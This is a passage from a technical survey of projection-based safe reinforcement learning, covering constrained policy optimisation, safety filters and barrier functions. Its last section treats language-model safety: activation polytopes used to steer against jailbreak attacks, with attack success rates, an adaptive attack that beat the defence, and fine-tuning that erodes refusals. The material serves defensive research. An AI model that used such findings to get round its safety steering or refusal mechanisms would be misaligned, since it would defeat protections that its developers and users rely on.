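Yang, Ji and colleagues (2022), in *Constrained Update Projection Approach to Safe Policy Optimization*, keep the two steps but object to the approximations. Their method, CUP, uses no linearisation in the weights and no Fisher matrix. The reward step maximises estimated improvement minus a penalty for moving away from the current policy. The projection step then minimises the KL divergence to the result, subject to

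$$\text{predicted cost}+\beta_k\sqrt{\mathrm{KL}(\pi_k,\pi)}\le d.$$

This restores the safety term that CPO drops, with a coefficient $\beta_k$ the user chooses. CUP solves both steps with ordinary gradient updates. It enforces the constraint with a multiplier that rises while the estimated cost is above the limit and falls otherwise.

The bound on the excess cost grows with the number of states, so it is infinite for a robot with continuous states. The bound also cannot hold as printed. It is proportional to $\beta_k$, which implies perfect safety at $\beta_k=0$. But at that value the safety term vanishes and only the predicted cost counts, as in CPO, and the robot's move from $(0.2,0.2)$ to $(0.5,0.5)$ passes that check with a true cost of 0.25.

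In its inventors' own tests, over ten random seeds, CUP stayed within the cost limit on all five simulated robot tasks that they tabulate. PCPO ended far above the limit on three of them, with a cost of 175 against a limit of 103 on *Ant*, 74 against 24.5 on *Swimmer* and 49 against 20 on *Humanoid*. These results are the reverse of those in the PCPO paper. Yang, Ji and colleagues attribute PCPO's violations to the convex approximations, which they expect to do more harm on large, complex control problems.

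### Results from 2026

*CSPO* (Belouadah, Kubler and Le Traon) introduces a Lagrangian method of the same name and compares it with eleven others on Safety Gymnasium, with five seeds, 10 million training steps and a cost limit of 25. Results for CPO, PCPO and CSPO on four of the tasks were:

| Task | CPO return | CPO cost | PCPO return | PCPO cost | CSPO return | CSPO cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
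| Ant | 3,056 | 19.6 | 1,729 | 18.5 | 3,232 | 24.5 |
| Humanoid | 6,213 | 18.3 | 4,706 | 14.7 | 6,497 | 18.0 |
| Hopper | 1,639 | 28.1 | 1,113 | 22.5 | 1,692 | 7.1 |
| PointGoal | 22.6 | 26.9 | 19.8 | 27.1 | 23.8 | 23.7 |

PCPO meets the limit on the three locomotion tasks, so the large violations in the 2022 tests do not recur. But its return is lower than CPO's on all four tasks, by 43% on *Ant*. Its results also vary more between seeds. On *Hopper*, the 95% confidence interval for its return is ±520, against ±102 for CPO. CUP exceeds the limit slightly on *Ant*, with a cost of 26.6, and by more on *PointButton*, with a cost of 30.1 ± 6.0.

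The other large comparison, in *SGPC* (Liu, Zhang and Cong, 2026), trains the methods for less time, with 1 million steps on four tasks and 3 million on another four. CPO ended above the cost limit of 25 on six of the eight tasks and CUP on two. The highest cost was 119, for CUP on *Walker2d*. Both versions of SGPC stayed below the limit on all eight tasks. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that CPO and CUP may need more training because they use only fresh data from the current policy, while SGPC reuses old data. The two comparisons support this, as CPO's cost on *Ant* was 35.2 after 1 million steps and 19.6 after 10 million.

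The standard deviations in this second comparison cover individual test runs as well as seeds. CPO's cost on *CarGoal* was 29.6 with a standard deviation of 108.5, so a few runs must have had costs many times the average. A limit on expected cost does not rule out such runs, as Cao and colleagues also note. Hao and colleagues instead compare violation rates on four navigation tasks. Their method had the lowest rate on three, against baselines that included CPO and CUP.

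PCPO's 2020 results are not a good reason to choose it today. In the 2022 tests it earned more reward than CPO on three of five tasks, but its cost was above the limit on all three. In the 2026 table above, it earned less reward than CPO on every task. *CAPSULE* (2026) adds that PCPO needs a lot of computation because both stages use second-order calculations. All these comparisons come from inventors of competing methods, though, and the conflicting results for PCPO show that performance depends heavily on the implementation and settings.

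### Noise and late corrections

A policy with high reward usually ends up close to the cost limit, where errors in the estimated cost determine whether the projection changes the policy. In the *Grid* experiments of Yang and colleagues, each update used 25 runs of 400 steps. If the total cost of a run has a standard deviation of 10, the average over 25 runs has a standard error of 2. A projection that puts the estimated cost exactly on the limit then leaves the true cost above the limit after about half the updates.

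Non-expansiveness limits the effect of an error in the point we project, but it doesn't protect against a wrong cost estimate, which moves the set itself. An error $e$ in the estimate shifts the boundary by $e/\|a\|$ in Euclidean distance. If the cost changes by 0.5 per unit of movement, an error of 2 shifts the projected policy by 4 units.

PCPO also corrects late, because the term with the maximum is zero until the predicted cost exceeds the limit. The policy therefore reaches the limit without slowing down and with no margin. Constrained trust region methods slow the approach with a barrier. A simple remedy in PCPO is to set the target below the limit. If the standard error is 2 and the projection is otherwise exact, a target 3.3 below the limit reduces the share of unsafe updates from half to about 5%. Four times as many runs per update would halve the necessary margin.

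### Overshoot in Lagrangian methods

Lagrangian methods oscillate for a different reason. They adjust the penalty weight by

$$\lambda_{k+1}=\max\big(0,\;\lambda_k+\eta_\lambda(J_C(\pi_k)-d)\big),$$

so $\lambda$ keeps rising as long as the policy is unsafe, even when the cost is already falling. By the time the cost reaches the limit, the penalty is too strong.

A small model shows the size of the effect. Let $x$ be the amount by which the cost exceeds the limit. Suppose that at each update the pursuit of reward adds 1 to $x$ and the penalty subtracts $\lambda$, so $x$ stays constant when $\lambda=1$. With $\eta_\lambda=0.1$ and both $x$ and $\lambda$ starting at zero, $x$ peaks at 4.1 at the sixth update. By the tenth update, $x$ is almost back to zero, but $\lambda$ has risen to 2.6. The cost then falls to 6.7 below the limit, $\lambda$ drops to zero, and the policy becomes unsafe again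 at the 24th update.

*CSPO* measures how long such violations last. After breaking the limit, PPO-Lag, a standard Lagrangian method, took an average of 14.0 epochs (of 20,000 training steps each) to become safe again on *Ant* and 7.1 on *PointGoal*. CUP took 21.4 and 9.3. CUP is designed as a projection method, but it computes its projection with a multiplier, so it can have the same delay.

Noise alone would not produce such long violations. If each epoch were unsafe with probability one half, independently of the others, the average violation would last two epochs. Short, irregular violations in a training log are a reason to use more runs per update or a stricter target, while long ones suggest a delayed correction.

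### Remedies for overshoot

PID control, an established remedy, also makes the penalty respond to the current excess and its rate of change. In the *CSPO* tests, it shortened violations from 14.0 to 8.9 epochs on *Ant*. On *PointGoal*, it shortened them only from 7.1 to 6.5, and the final return was 6.4 instead of 21.8.

CSPO uses an immediate correction as well as the multiplier. The shortest step back to the linearised limit has length $x/\|a\|$, where $x$ is again the excess. CSPO adds a term to the training objective that pulls the policy a fraction $\alpha$ of this distance. This term is a partial Euclidean projection, and it vanishes when the policy is safe, so it does not change the solutions of the constrained problem. In the small model, a correction of half the current excess lowers the peak from 4.1 to 1.65, and the later swings stay within 0.2 of the limit.

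CSPO's violations lasted 5.2 epochs on *Ant* and 3.1 on *PointGoal*. With $\alpha=0$ the method reduces to PPO-Lag, so comparing the two isolates the effect of the correction fairly well. The number of violations fell from 112 to 66 on *PointGoal*, but was about the same on *Ant* (123 against 122) and rose from 83 to 104 on *PointButton*. The method also needs a reliable cost gradient, which is hard to get when costs are rare or change abruptly.

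After the policy returns to safety, the ordinary multiplier falls and the reward pushes the policy out again. To address this, SGPC, from Liu and colleagues, adds a second multiplier that never falls. For each sampled state in which a learned estimate predicts too much cost, SGPC tries 16 or 64 random changes to the action and picks one that lowers the predicted excess while changing the action only slightly. Training then pulls the policy towards that action with a strength set by the second multiplier. If no change helps, the pull is zero, but it returns at full strength when the policy next becomes unsafe.

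On *Walker2d*, adding SGPC to a Lagrangian method lowered the average cost from 27.1 to 1.5 and its standard deviation from 36.9 to 3.1, while the return rose from 921 to 2,831. On *PointButton*, the cost fell from 26.9 to 14.4, but the return also fell, from 32.6 to 29.4. SGPC uses a learned cost estimate to select which actions to correct, so it provides no guidance where that estimate is too low.

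## Projecting each action while the policy runs

The methods of the previous section change the policy during training and limit its average cost. A *safety filter* corrects single actions instead. At every step, the policy proposes an action $u$, and the filter replaces it with the nearest action that is safe in the current state $x$:

$$\Phi(x,u)=\arg\min_{v\in\mathcal U(x)}\tfrac12\|v-u\|^2.$$

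The filter leaves safe actions unchanged and works with any policy, even an untrained one. In *Enforcing Ellipsoidal Constraints in Neural Networks with a Polynomial Safety Layer* (2026), a simulated drone with a filter avoided the walls of indoor mazes before its policy could navigate them.

Whether the filter keeps the system safe depends on which actions are in the safe set, $\mathcal U(x)$. Gros, Zanon and Bemporad (2020), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Projection on a Safe Set*, distinguish actions that break no limit now from actions after which the system can still meet its limits at all later times. The set must contain only actions of the second kind, as the earlier example of the car close behind a stopped lorry shows.

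### Where the safe actions come from

One source is a *control barrier function* $h$, which measures the remaining safety margin. It is positive inside the safe region and zero on its edge. The filter permits only actions with

$$\dot h\ge-\alpha h,$$

where $\dot h$ is the rate at which the margin changes. The margin may shrink, but more and more slowly as it runs out. It follows that $h(t)\ge e^{-\alpha t}h(0)$, so a system that starts with some margin always keeps some. For a robot approaching a wall, $h$ can be the distance to the wall. With $\alpha=1$ per second, the robot may approach at up to 2 m/s from two metres away and 0.5 m/s from half a metre.

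Many robots are *control-affine*, meaning that the action $u$ enters the equations of motion linearly, as in $\dot x=f(x)+g(x)u$. Then $\dot h$ is linear in $u$, so the actions that satisfy the barrier condition form a half-space, even if the safe region is not convex. For the round post of radius 1, $h=\|x\|-1$, and a robot that controls its velocity $v$ may choose any $v$ with $\frac{x}{\|x\|}\cdot v\ge-\alpha h$.

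These formulas assume continuous time. In *CBF-RL*, Yang, Werner and colleagues (2025) prove that for a robot that controls its velocity, the guarantee also holds approximately in a simulator that advances in small time steps, with an error that vanishes as the steps shrink. *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification* (2026) notes that when the dynamics are not control-affine, the filter has to solve a nonconvex problem, which makes its computing time difficult to bound.

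A second source is a *robust control invariant set*. From every state in such a set, some action keeps the next state in the set under every possible disturbance. The filter permits only such actions. Suppose a cart moves from $x$ to $x+u+w$, with an unknown disturbance $w$ between −0.1 and 0.1, and must stay between −1 and 1. At $x=0.5$, the safe actions run from −1.4 to 0.4.

*Leveraging Analytic Gradients in Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Walter, Markgraf and colleagues, 2025) proves that this set of actions is convex if the dynamics are linearised and the invariant set is a zonotope, a convex polytope that is symmetric about its centre. The possible next states form a fixed shape, and the action only shifts it. If two shifts keep the shape inside a convex set, every shift between them does too.

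A third source is reachability analysis, which computes the states the system can reach. A variant that needs less computation simulates a single future. In *Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* (2025), the filter simulates the proposed action followed by a fixed number of steps under a fallback policy. This filter had no violations in the experiments. A version that replaced the simulation with a neural network's estimate greatly reduced violations during training but had no formal guarantee.

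### What convexity costs

An action has few coordinates. The robot arm and humanoids in this section have 7 to 29 joints, while even a small policy network has thousands of weights. Barrier conditions and zonotopes also usually give convex sets, so Markgraf and colleagues can reasonably treat convexity as a mild assumption here.

A convex set can still exclude the useful actions. Suppose the robot is at $(-3,0)$ and drives straight at the post with velocity $(1,0)$. The barrier condition only caps its speed towards the post. The projection adds no sideways movement, so the robot stays safe but slows down, creeps up to the post and never goes around it.

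The set of safe actions is not convex when a car can pass an obstacle on either side but can't drive through it. Let the action $x$ be the car's lateral position as it passes the obstacle, with $x\le1$ and $x\ge4$ safe. A proposal of 2.4 projects to 1 and a proposal of 2.6 projects to 4, so the projected action jumps by 3 as the proposal crosses 2.5.

With noise of standard deviation 0.2, a proposal of 2.4 exceeds 2.5 in 31% of steps. At 50 independent decisions per second, the command switches sides about 21 times a second. Each command is safe, but a real car responds with a delay, so it ends up near the average command, 1.9, and hits the obstacle.

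Any filter that leaves every safe action unchanged must jump somewhere, because a continuous map would send the connected range of proposals to a connected set, and the two safe intervals are not connected. The designer can remove the jump by allowing only one side, as a convex inner approximation does, but this excludes the safe actions on the other side. Alternatively, the filter can keep the jump but switch less often, by staying on its current side unless the other is nearer by more than 1. It then switches up only when the proposal is above 3 and down only when it is below 2, which reduces the switching to about once every eight seconds. A wider band would reduce it further.

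Convex sets don't rule out rapid switching either. *Multi-Step Model Predictive Safety Filters* (2023) describes *chattering*, in which a policy keeps pushing towards a boundary and the filter keeps pushing it back. This can be dangerous because the filter's model may be inaccurate for such rapid changes. *Practical Considerations for Discrete-Time Implementations of Continuous-Time Control Barrier Function-Based Safety Filters* (2024) reports that a real quadrotor's thrust command oscillated at high frequency near states where any action satisfies the barrier condition, and the quadrotor left its safe set. Changing the safe set to avoid those states stopped both the chattering and the violations.

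### Projection layers for nonconvex sets

A *projection layer* is a differentiable projection built into the network as its last layer. *Pinet*, by Grontas, Terpin and colleagues (2025), handles only convex constraints. *Provably Safe, Yet Scalable Reinforcement Learning* (2026) also projects onto a convex set, which it derives for each state from a backup controller.

Layers for curved constraints usually linearise the constraint, project, and repeat. *HardNet++* (2026) targets nonlinear constraints whose projection has no formula. *Self-Supervised Path Planning in Unstructured Environments via Global-Guided Differentiable Hard Constraint Projection* (2026) repeats the linearised step until the violation is below a tolerance or it reaches a step limit. The limit makes the computing time predictable, but the path may still collide if the projection stops there.

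*DisjunctiveNet* (2026) handles unions of polyhedra. It treats the output and its distance from the proposal as one point, and replaces the set of all such points with its convex hull, the smallest convex set that contains it. For a single union, the nearest point in this hull gives a safe output unless there is a tie. For example, a proposal of 2.5 is equally far from the edges of an obstacle between 1 and 4. Every value from 1 to 4 then has the same score, so a solver may return a position inside the obstacle. If several unions apply at once, the exact hull must cover every combination of their pieces, up to 1,024 for ten rules with two pieces each.

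The ShardNet controller avoids the relaxation by projecting onto one chosen piece. In *Convex Safety Filtering via Spectral Selection for Nonconvex Safe Sets*, Paredes Salazar, Usevitch and Goel (2026) use the current state to choose the piece. For example, a robot is clear of a box when it is beyond at least one of the box's faces, so their filter selects a face the robot is already beyond and requires only that the robot stay beyond that one. This gives a convex set of actions at each step, with a guaranteed margin. They tested the filter on a simulated double integrator. The argument about jumps applies to all of these layers, so a designer still has to decide when the robot may change sides.

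### What the projection hides from learning

Suppose the safe actions satisfy $n^\top u\le b$, where $n$ is a vector of length 1 that points out of the set. An unsafe proposal projects to

$$\Phi(u)=u-(n^\top u-b)\,n.$$

With $n=(0.6,0.8)$ and $b=1$, the proposals $(1.2,1.6)$ and $(3,4)$ both project to $(0.6,0.8)$, as do all others on the ray from $(0.6,0.8)$ through them. Markgraf and colleagues call this *action aliasing*. All these proposals receive the same reward, so the reward can't be used to tell which of them was closer to being safe.

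Differentiating the formula gives the Jacobian, the matrix that describes how small changes in the proposal affect the executed action:

$$\frac{\partial\Phi}{\partial u}=I-nn^\top.$$

If the return's gradient with respect to the executed action is $g$, its gradient with respect to the proposal is $g-(n^\top g)\,n$, which has no component along $n$. For $g=(1,-2)$ the result is $(1.6,-1.2)$, which is parallel to the boundary. The original $g$ also pointed into the safe set, towards better actions, but the projection removes this component, so the policy can learn to move along the boundary but not into the interior.

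If two faces bind at a corner in two dimensions, the whole gradient vanishes. It also vanishes for any unsafe proposal when the action is a single number. In the two-interval example, the derivative is zero just below and just above 2.5, so we cannot tell from this gradient that passing on the other side would be better.

Gros and colleagues also derive the Jacobian for curved constraints. For a proposal at distance 5 from the centre of the disc of radius 1, projection reduces the component of the gradient along the boundary to a fifth. For a proposal 0.01 from the centre of the post, projection multiplies that component by 100, just as it did errors in position.

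### A filter in the environment or in the policy

Markgraf and colleagues compare two ways to train with a filter, both for algorithms with a *critic*, a second network that estimates future return. If the filter is part of the *environment*, the learning algorithm has no information about it, and the critic evaluates proposed actions. A perfect critic would give all aliased proposals the same value, so its gradient along $n$ would be zero. If the filter is part of the *policy*, the critic evaluates only executed actions, and its gradient reaches the policy network through the filter's Jacobian, which also removes the component along $n$.

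They prove that the best achievable return is the same in both cases. The training updates are also identical for algorithms with a random policy and a critic that rates states instead of actions, but they differ for deterministic policies. A real critic is never perfectly flat, and its errors may leave a usable slope, while the Jacobian always removes the component. The theory therefore predicts more trouble when the filter is in the policy.

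A common remedy in the environment version is to subtract a penalty $w\|u-\Phi(x,u)\|^2$ from the reward. In the policy version, changing the reward does not fix the Jacobian. One can instead add the squared distance to the training loss, but this term is zero for safe actions, so it pulls proposals only to the boundary. Markgraf and colleagues propose a second critic that predicts the total future penalty of each proposal. This critic can also favour actions well inside the set, because they make later interventions less likely.

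They tested these variants on four simulated tasks: balancing a pendulum, balancing a quadrotor, steering a point robot past obstacles, and running a home's battery and heat pump. The table shows returns averaged over seven training runs for TD3, an algorithm with a deterministic policy. Higher (less negative) returns are better. The variants with a penalty use the best of four values of $w$.

| Task | Environment | Environment, penalty | Policy | Policy, distance loss | Policy, penalty critic |
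|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum | −11.5 | −13.2 | −10.5 | −8.1 | −7.5 |
| Quadrotor | −49.4 | −42.8 | −66.3 | −49.3 | −44.3 |
| Obstacles | −34.2 | −32.7 | −51.3 | −26.1 | −31.0 |
| Energy | −16.1 | −18.7 | −26.5 | −13.6 | −12.6 |

The filter in the environment does better on three tasks when no remedies are used, as predicted. Once remedies are added, one of the policy versions is the best or close to it on every task. However, $w$ was chosen by its test results, which makes the improved variants look better than they should, and the policy version takes 3 to 12 times as long to train.

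The penalty also needs careful tuning. On the quadrotor it reduced the average number of interventions from 194 to 46, but on the pendulum the largest weight lowered the return to −45.5. With a random policy on the obstacle task, a weight of 1 even raised interventions from 57 to 100 and lowered the return from −19.5 to −50.2. The shortest safe path in that task runs close to the obstacles, so safety and reward conflict. The unmodified filter in the environment is a sensible baseline for a first attempt.

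### Biased gradients and other ways to learn

The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) advises training the critic on the executed action, since that action produced the outcome. With a deterministic policy, this is sound only if the policy gradient includes the projection's Jacobian. Gros and colleagues show that omitting the Jacobian generally biases the gradient. In the half-space example, the algorithm would follow $(1,-2)$ instead of $(1.6,-1.2)$.

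A random policy has a different problem because projection can place many of its actions exactly on a limit, where their distribution has no density. For example, if the proposals follow a normal distribution centred on the limit, half of the executed actions lie exactly on it. Gros and colleagues prove that the gradient estimate is unbiased if the algorithm uses the probability of the original proposal and the advantage of the executed action.

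Q-learning, which estimates the value of every action and picks the best, has no such simple correction. Suppose the estimated value is $-(u_1-1)^2-9(u_2-1)^2$ and the safe actions satisfy $u_1+u_2\le1$. The best action overall is $(1,1)$. Projecting it onto the safe set gives $(0.5,0.5)$, which has a value of −2.5, while the best safe action is $(0.1,0.9)$, with a value of −0.9. The projection treats both coordinates alike, although an error in the second lowers the value nine times as much as an equal error in the first. Gros and colleagues therefore recommend maximising the estimated value directly over the safe set.

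Suttle, Sharma and colleagues (2024), in *Sampling-based Safe Reinforcement Learning for Nonlinear Dynamical Systems*, object that the learning algorithm loses its convergence guarantees when actions are projected. They instead restrict the random policy to the safe set, for instance by redrawing actions until one is safe, and prove that learning with the restricted policy converges. Redrawing only requires checking whether an action is safe, so the safe set can be nonconvex. In the two-interval example, the probability of choosing an action from each interval then changes smoothly as the policy's centre moves past 2.5. But if only 1% of draws are safe, each action takes about 100 draws.

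Walter and colleagues study algorithms that differentiate through the simulator, for which aliasing matters more. On their quadrotor task, the return fell from −157 without a filter to −333 with projection. On the pendulum, whose action is a single number, 2 of 10 runs with projection never learned the task, compared with 1 of 10 without a filter. Adding the squared distance to the loss brought performance back to about the level of unfiltered training.

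They also tested the *ray mask*, which moves every action towards the centre of the safe set. If the safe actions form a disc of radius 1 inside a disc of possible actions of radius 5, it divides each action's distance from the centre by 5. The outward part of the gradient shrinks to a fifth instead of vanishing, but a safe action at distance 1 also moves to distance 0.2. The ray mask's return on the quadrotor was −251, better than plain projection's. Like the shrinking towards a safe centre described earlier, it only requires the safe set to be star-shaped. Training on the pendulum took 7.5 to 10 times as long with the ray mask as without a filter, and about 5 times as long with projection.

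### Trials on real robots

In *Safe Execution of RL Policies via Acceleration-based CBF-QP Constraint Enforcement*, Muraccioli, Cariou and colleagues (2026) added a filter to trained policies on two robots. The filter enforces limits on joint position, speed and torque, and prevents the robot from colliding with itself. All these conditions are linear in the joint accelerations, so the safe set is convex. On an H1 humanoid, the filter reduced violations from 10.04 to 0.80 per second for a policy whose training already penalised them. On a seven-joint arm, it eliminated violations.

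At 0.80 violations per second, the robot still has 48 a minute, although the same filter had none in simulation. Muraccioli and colleagues attribute the difference to model error. Their barrier condition limits a joint's acceleration to $\lambda$ times the gap between its speed and its speed limit. If the real acceleration differs from the prediction by at most $\delta$, a joint that starts within its limit can exceed it by at most $\delta/\lambda$. With $\lambda=20$ per second and $\delta=2$ rad/s², that is 0.1 rad/s, so lowering the filter's speed limit by this amount would restore the guarantee. Foot impacts are a likely cause of the remaining violations, because the filter estimates outside forces with a delay. If no acceleration satisfies all the conditions, the bound no longer applies and the robot needs a fallback.

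A filter can prevent harm and still make the robot fail at its task. *From Demonstrations to Safe Deployment* (2025) tested policies that had learned from human demonstrations. Without a filter, the robot was in an unsafe state 56% of the time. With a filter that brakes along the planned path, there were no violations. A barrier-function filter often pushed the robot into situations that the demonstrations did not cover, and the policy struggled to recover. Projecting to the nearest safe action can therefore take the robot far from its training data. Braking avoids this, but *Intervention-Robust VLA* (2026) points out that it cannot help when the planned path is blocked. That paper instead trains the policy on demonstrations that complete the task along different paths.

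Another solution is to train the policy with the filter. In the maze experiments, adding the filter only after training prevented wall contacts, but fewer flights reached the goal. With limited data, a policy trained with the filter reached the goal more often than one trained without it. *Turning Safety into Competence* (2026) also uses the same filter in training and deployment, so that the policy learns strategies that rarely trigger it.

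Many hardware reports contain no safety statistics. *FAITH* (2026) shows a 29-joint G1 humanoid using a learned filter to avoid boxes while recovering from a push, but gives no violation rates for the real robot. *SEA-Nav* (2026), on four-legged robots, smooths its barrier function to make it differentiable for training, and states that the result has no certified guarantee.

### Removing the filter

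A policy trained with a filter may learn to rely on it. On Markgraf and colleagues' quadrotor task, the filter's 194 interventions show that the unpenalised policy regularly proposed unsafe actions. The safety guarantee applies to the policy and filter together, so it no longer holds if the filter is removed.

Yang, Werner and colleagues nevertheless aim to remove the filter at deployment. They filter actions during training and reward the policy for proposing safe ones. A G1 humanoid trained this way avoided obstacles and climbed stairs without a filter. *HULK* (2026) uses a similar scheme and states that the deployed policy does not inherit the barrier function's guarantee.

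Counting interventions helps estimate the risk of running the policy without the filter. Filtered and unfiltered runs are the same until the first intervention. If the filter is valid, an unfiltered run is therefore at most as likely to become unsafe as a filtered run is to contain an intervention. If 300 independent filtered runs contain no interventions, the chance that an unfiltered run becomes unsafe is below 1% with 95% confidence, provided the robot later meets the same conditions as in the tests.

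## Projecting the weights and activations of language models

Nobody can write down which of a language model's replies are safe, as a robot's designer often can for its actions, because the harm in a reply depends on its meaning. Researchers therefore learn a safe set for the model's activations from labelled examples, or confine changes in its weights to a chosen subspace. These sets mostly have flat sides, which makes projecting onto them easy, but it is harder to determine whether they correspond to safe behaviour.

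### Learning a polytope from safe and unsafe text

The Safety Polytope of Chen and colleagues acts on the activations of a single layer. For their attack experiments, they recorded the activation at layer 20 for every token a model generated while under attack. If a reply was unsafe, they labelled all its tokens unsafe, including harmless words such as "the".

An encoder turns each activation $h$ into a longer list of features $f$. Each facet $k$ has a direction $\phi_k$ and a threshold $\xi_k$, and a token counts as safe if $\phi_k^\top f\le\xi_k$ for every facet. Apart from terms that keep the features sparse and the directions short, training minimises

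$$\sum_{\text{safe}}\sum_k\max(0,\,\kappa+\phi_k^\top f-\xi_k)\;+\sum_{\text{unsafe}}\max(0,\,\kappa-\phi_z^\top f+\xi_z).$$

A safe example adds to this loss unless it lies inside every facet by the margin $\kappa$. An unsafe example only has to lie outside one facet $z$, initially the one it violates most. The algorithm then reassigns some unsafe examples to other facets they violate, so they do not all depend on the same one. Adding facets improved the defence up to about 20 or 30, although many facets stayed inactive.

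Chen and colleagues motivate the polytope with a theorem that applies the hidden convexity of visit frequencies to a policy's average features. But the method checks single activations, and the theorem does not imply that a blend of two safe activations is safe.

### Convex in the features but not in the activations

The encoder computes $f=\max(0,\,Wh+b)$ entry by entry, so each feature is a convex function of $h$. The facet cuts out a convex set of activations if all entries of $\phi_k$ are non-negative, but training does not restrict their signs. Suppose $h$ is a single number with features $\max(0,h)$ and $\max(0,-h)$. The facet $-f_1-f_2\le-1$ has a straight boundary in feature space, but $h$ satisfies it when $h\le-1$ or $h\ge1$, so the safe activations form two separate pieces.

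Without the encoder, the set is convex in the activations, but it did not protect Ministral-8B. Averaged over seven kinds of attack, 51.5% of attacks succeeded without the encoder, compared with 1.7% with it and 47.9% when the model had no defence. On Qwen2-1.5B, the encoder made little difference. The encoder also expands the activation to 16,384 features, so the improvement on Ministral-8B may come from the extra capacity rather than from nonconvexity.

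### Moving an activation back inside

When a token's activation violates a facet, the method looks for the nearest activation that violates none:

$$\min_{h'}\|h-h'\|_1\quad\text{subject to}\quad\phi_k^\top f(h')\le\xi_k\text{ for every }k.$$

The distance is the sum of the absolute changes in the entries. Under this distance, even a convex set can have many nearest points. For example, if the set is $x+y\le0$ and the starting point is $(1,1)$, then $(1,-1)$, $(0,0)$ and $(-1,1)$ are all nearest points, at distance 2.

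The method solves this problem only approximately, by taking 100 gradient steps on the distance plus a penalty for each violated facet, with a penalty weight $\lambda$ fixed in advance. With one violated facet whose slope in the activations is $a$, the best solution leaves the activation unchanged unless $\lambda$ times the largest absolute entry of $a$ exceeds 1. The weight for Ministral was 0.25, so this entry had to exceed 4. For Qwen2, the loss also contains a term with a weight of 5,000 that pushes the activation deeper into the polytope, so even an exact solution would not be the nearest safe point. The activation may still violate a facet after the last step, so a user should check the facets again.

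Chen and colleagues compared the polytope with an ordinary neural classifier that had the same number of parameters. They used each one both to classify tokens and to steer activations. The attack figures below are averages over nine kinds of attack:

| Model | Accuracy, polytope | Accuracy, neural classifier | Attack success, no defence | Attack success, polytope | Attack success, neural classifier |
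|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama2-7B | 91.2% | 97.3% | 12.9% | 0.3% | 5.1% |
| Ministral-8B | 90.8% | 92.9% | 55.8% | 3.3% | 40.5% |
| Qwen2-1.5B | 84.0% | 87.6% | 27.6% | 11.8% | 16.4% |

The neural classifier is more accurate on every model but steers worse. Accuracy only requires putting each example on the correct side of the classifier's boundary, while steering also requires that the shortest way across the boundary lead to activations that produce safe text. Tiny changes to the input are known to flip a neural classifier's output, and such changes may leave the model's reply as harmful as before.

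The 11.8% for Qwen2 comes almost entirely from one adaptive attack, which succeeded every time with or without the polytope. Across the other eight attacks, steering reduced the success rate from 18.5% to 0.8%. An average over attacks is therefore a poor guide to how the model performs against someone who can choose the most effective attack.

Steering sometimes makes the text incoherent, especially on Ministral. An incoherent reply counts as a successful defence because it does no harm, so broken replies may account for some of the reduction from 55.8% to 3.3%. Steering barely changed Ministral's score on MMLU, a multiple-choice knowledge test, which went from 63.4% to 63.3%. When Chen and colleagues instead replaced every flagged token with "Sorry", the score fell to 28.5%. The polytope must therefore have flagged many harmless answers, which steering mostly left correct.

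### Cones and cylinders

Flat facets may not be the best shape for the boundary of the safe set. *Geometry-Guided Constraint Learning for LLM Safety Classification* (Uehara, Imai and colleagues, 2026) encloses the unsafe activations in cones. Each cone has a tip $a$, an axis and a learned half-angle $\alpha$. A feature vector $z$ is unsafe if, for at least one cone, the direction from $a$ to $z$ is within $\alpha$ of the axis. The safe set is everything outside the cones, so it is not convex when $\alpha$ is below 90 degrees. At 90 degrees, the cone becomes a half-space and the boundary is flat. The paper also tries cylinders, for which the safe set is a slab between two parallel planes with a round hole through it.

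They trained one classifier of each type on Qwen3.5-9B's activations for about 268,000 examples from BeaverTails, a dataset of safe and unsafe replies. The cones classified 95.6% of the test examples correctly, the cylinders 95.0% and the polytope 94.0%. The cones were the most accurate in 9 of the 14 harm categories, and the polytope in none.

Curvature may not explain the polytope's lower score. Of the 36 cylinders, 27 shrank to a radius of zero, which leaves only the two parallel planes, yet this mostly flat classifier beat the polytope by one point. Uehara and colleagues attribute the polytope's deficit to the lengths of its facet directions, which ranged from 4.9 to 17.3 because training did not normalise them. The cones and cylinders use directions of length 1. They did not test a polytope with normalised directions. When they trained a separate classifier for each category and started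 the cone and the polytope from the same kind of learned features, the cone did better in five categories, worse in five and equally well in two.

The study covers classification, not steering. Steering activations out of a cone would have the same problem as leaving the round post, since two almost identical activations near the axis could end up far apart.

High accuracy on a dataset is also weak evidence of usefulness as a filter. In a test on 482 prompts with Qwen2-1.5B, adding a polytope filter raised the share of harmful prompts blocked from 82.4% to 84.1% but lowered the share of helpful prompts allowed from 96.5% to 89.3%.

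Research on refusal has found a different kind of cone. Earlier work had found a single direction in activation space that controls whether a model refuses a request. In *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models*, Wollschläger, Elstner and colleagues (2025) found cones of such directions. Each cone consists of all combinations $\sum_i\lambda_ib_i$ of a few perpendicular vectors $b_i$, with $\lambda_i\ge0$. These cones are convex, but they contain directions that promote refusal and are not sets of safe activations. Wollschläger and colleagues also show that perpendicular directions need not be independent. Because later layers are nonlinear, a change along one direction can alter the effect of another. A projection that leaves a protected direction untouched may therefore still change the behaviour that depends on it.

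### Projecting fine-tuning updates

Fine-tuning, or further training on a new task, can weaken a model's refusals even when the new data are harmless. In *The Geometry of Alignment Collapse*, Springer, Lee and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned Qwen3-1.7B on 100 randomly chosen school maths problems. The average harmfulness of its replies to harmful requests rose from 1.24 to 3.42 on a scale from 1 to 5.

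One way to try to prevent this is to project the weight update $\Delta$. Suppose the columns of $U$ are perpendicular vectors of length 1. Projecting the update *onto* the subspace they span gives $UU^\top\Delta$, and projecting it *away* from that subspace leaves $\Delta-UU^\top\Delta$. Subspaces are convex, so both projections are exact, unique and non-expansive.

Safe LoRA (Hsu et al., 2024) is an early example of projecting onto a subspace. It applies to LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that takes little compute because it trains only a small addition to the weights. Safe LoRA projects this update onto the subspace defined by the difference between the weights of a safety-trained model and those of its untrained base version. *Preventing Safety Drift in Large Language Models*, mentioned in the first section, does nearly the opposite by avoiding directions that affect the model's outputs on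 harmful prompts. If safety is most easily changed along the directions in which safe and base models differ, projecting onto them could confine the update to the most sensitive part of the weights.

### Testing whether the subspace is specific to safety

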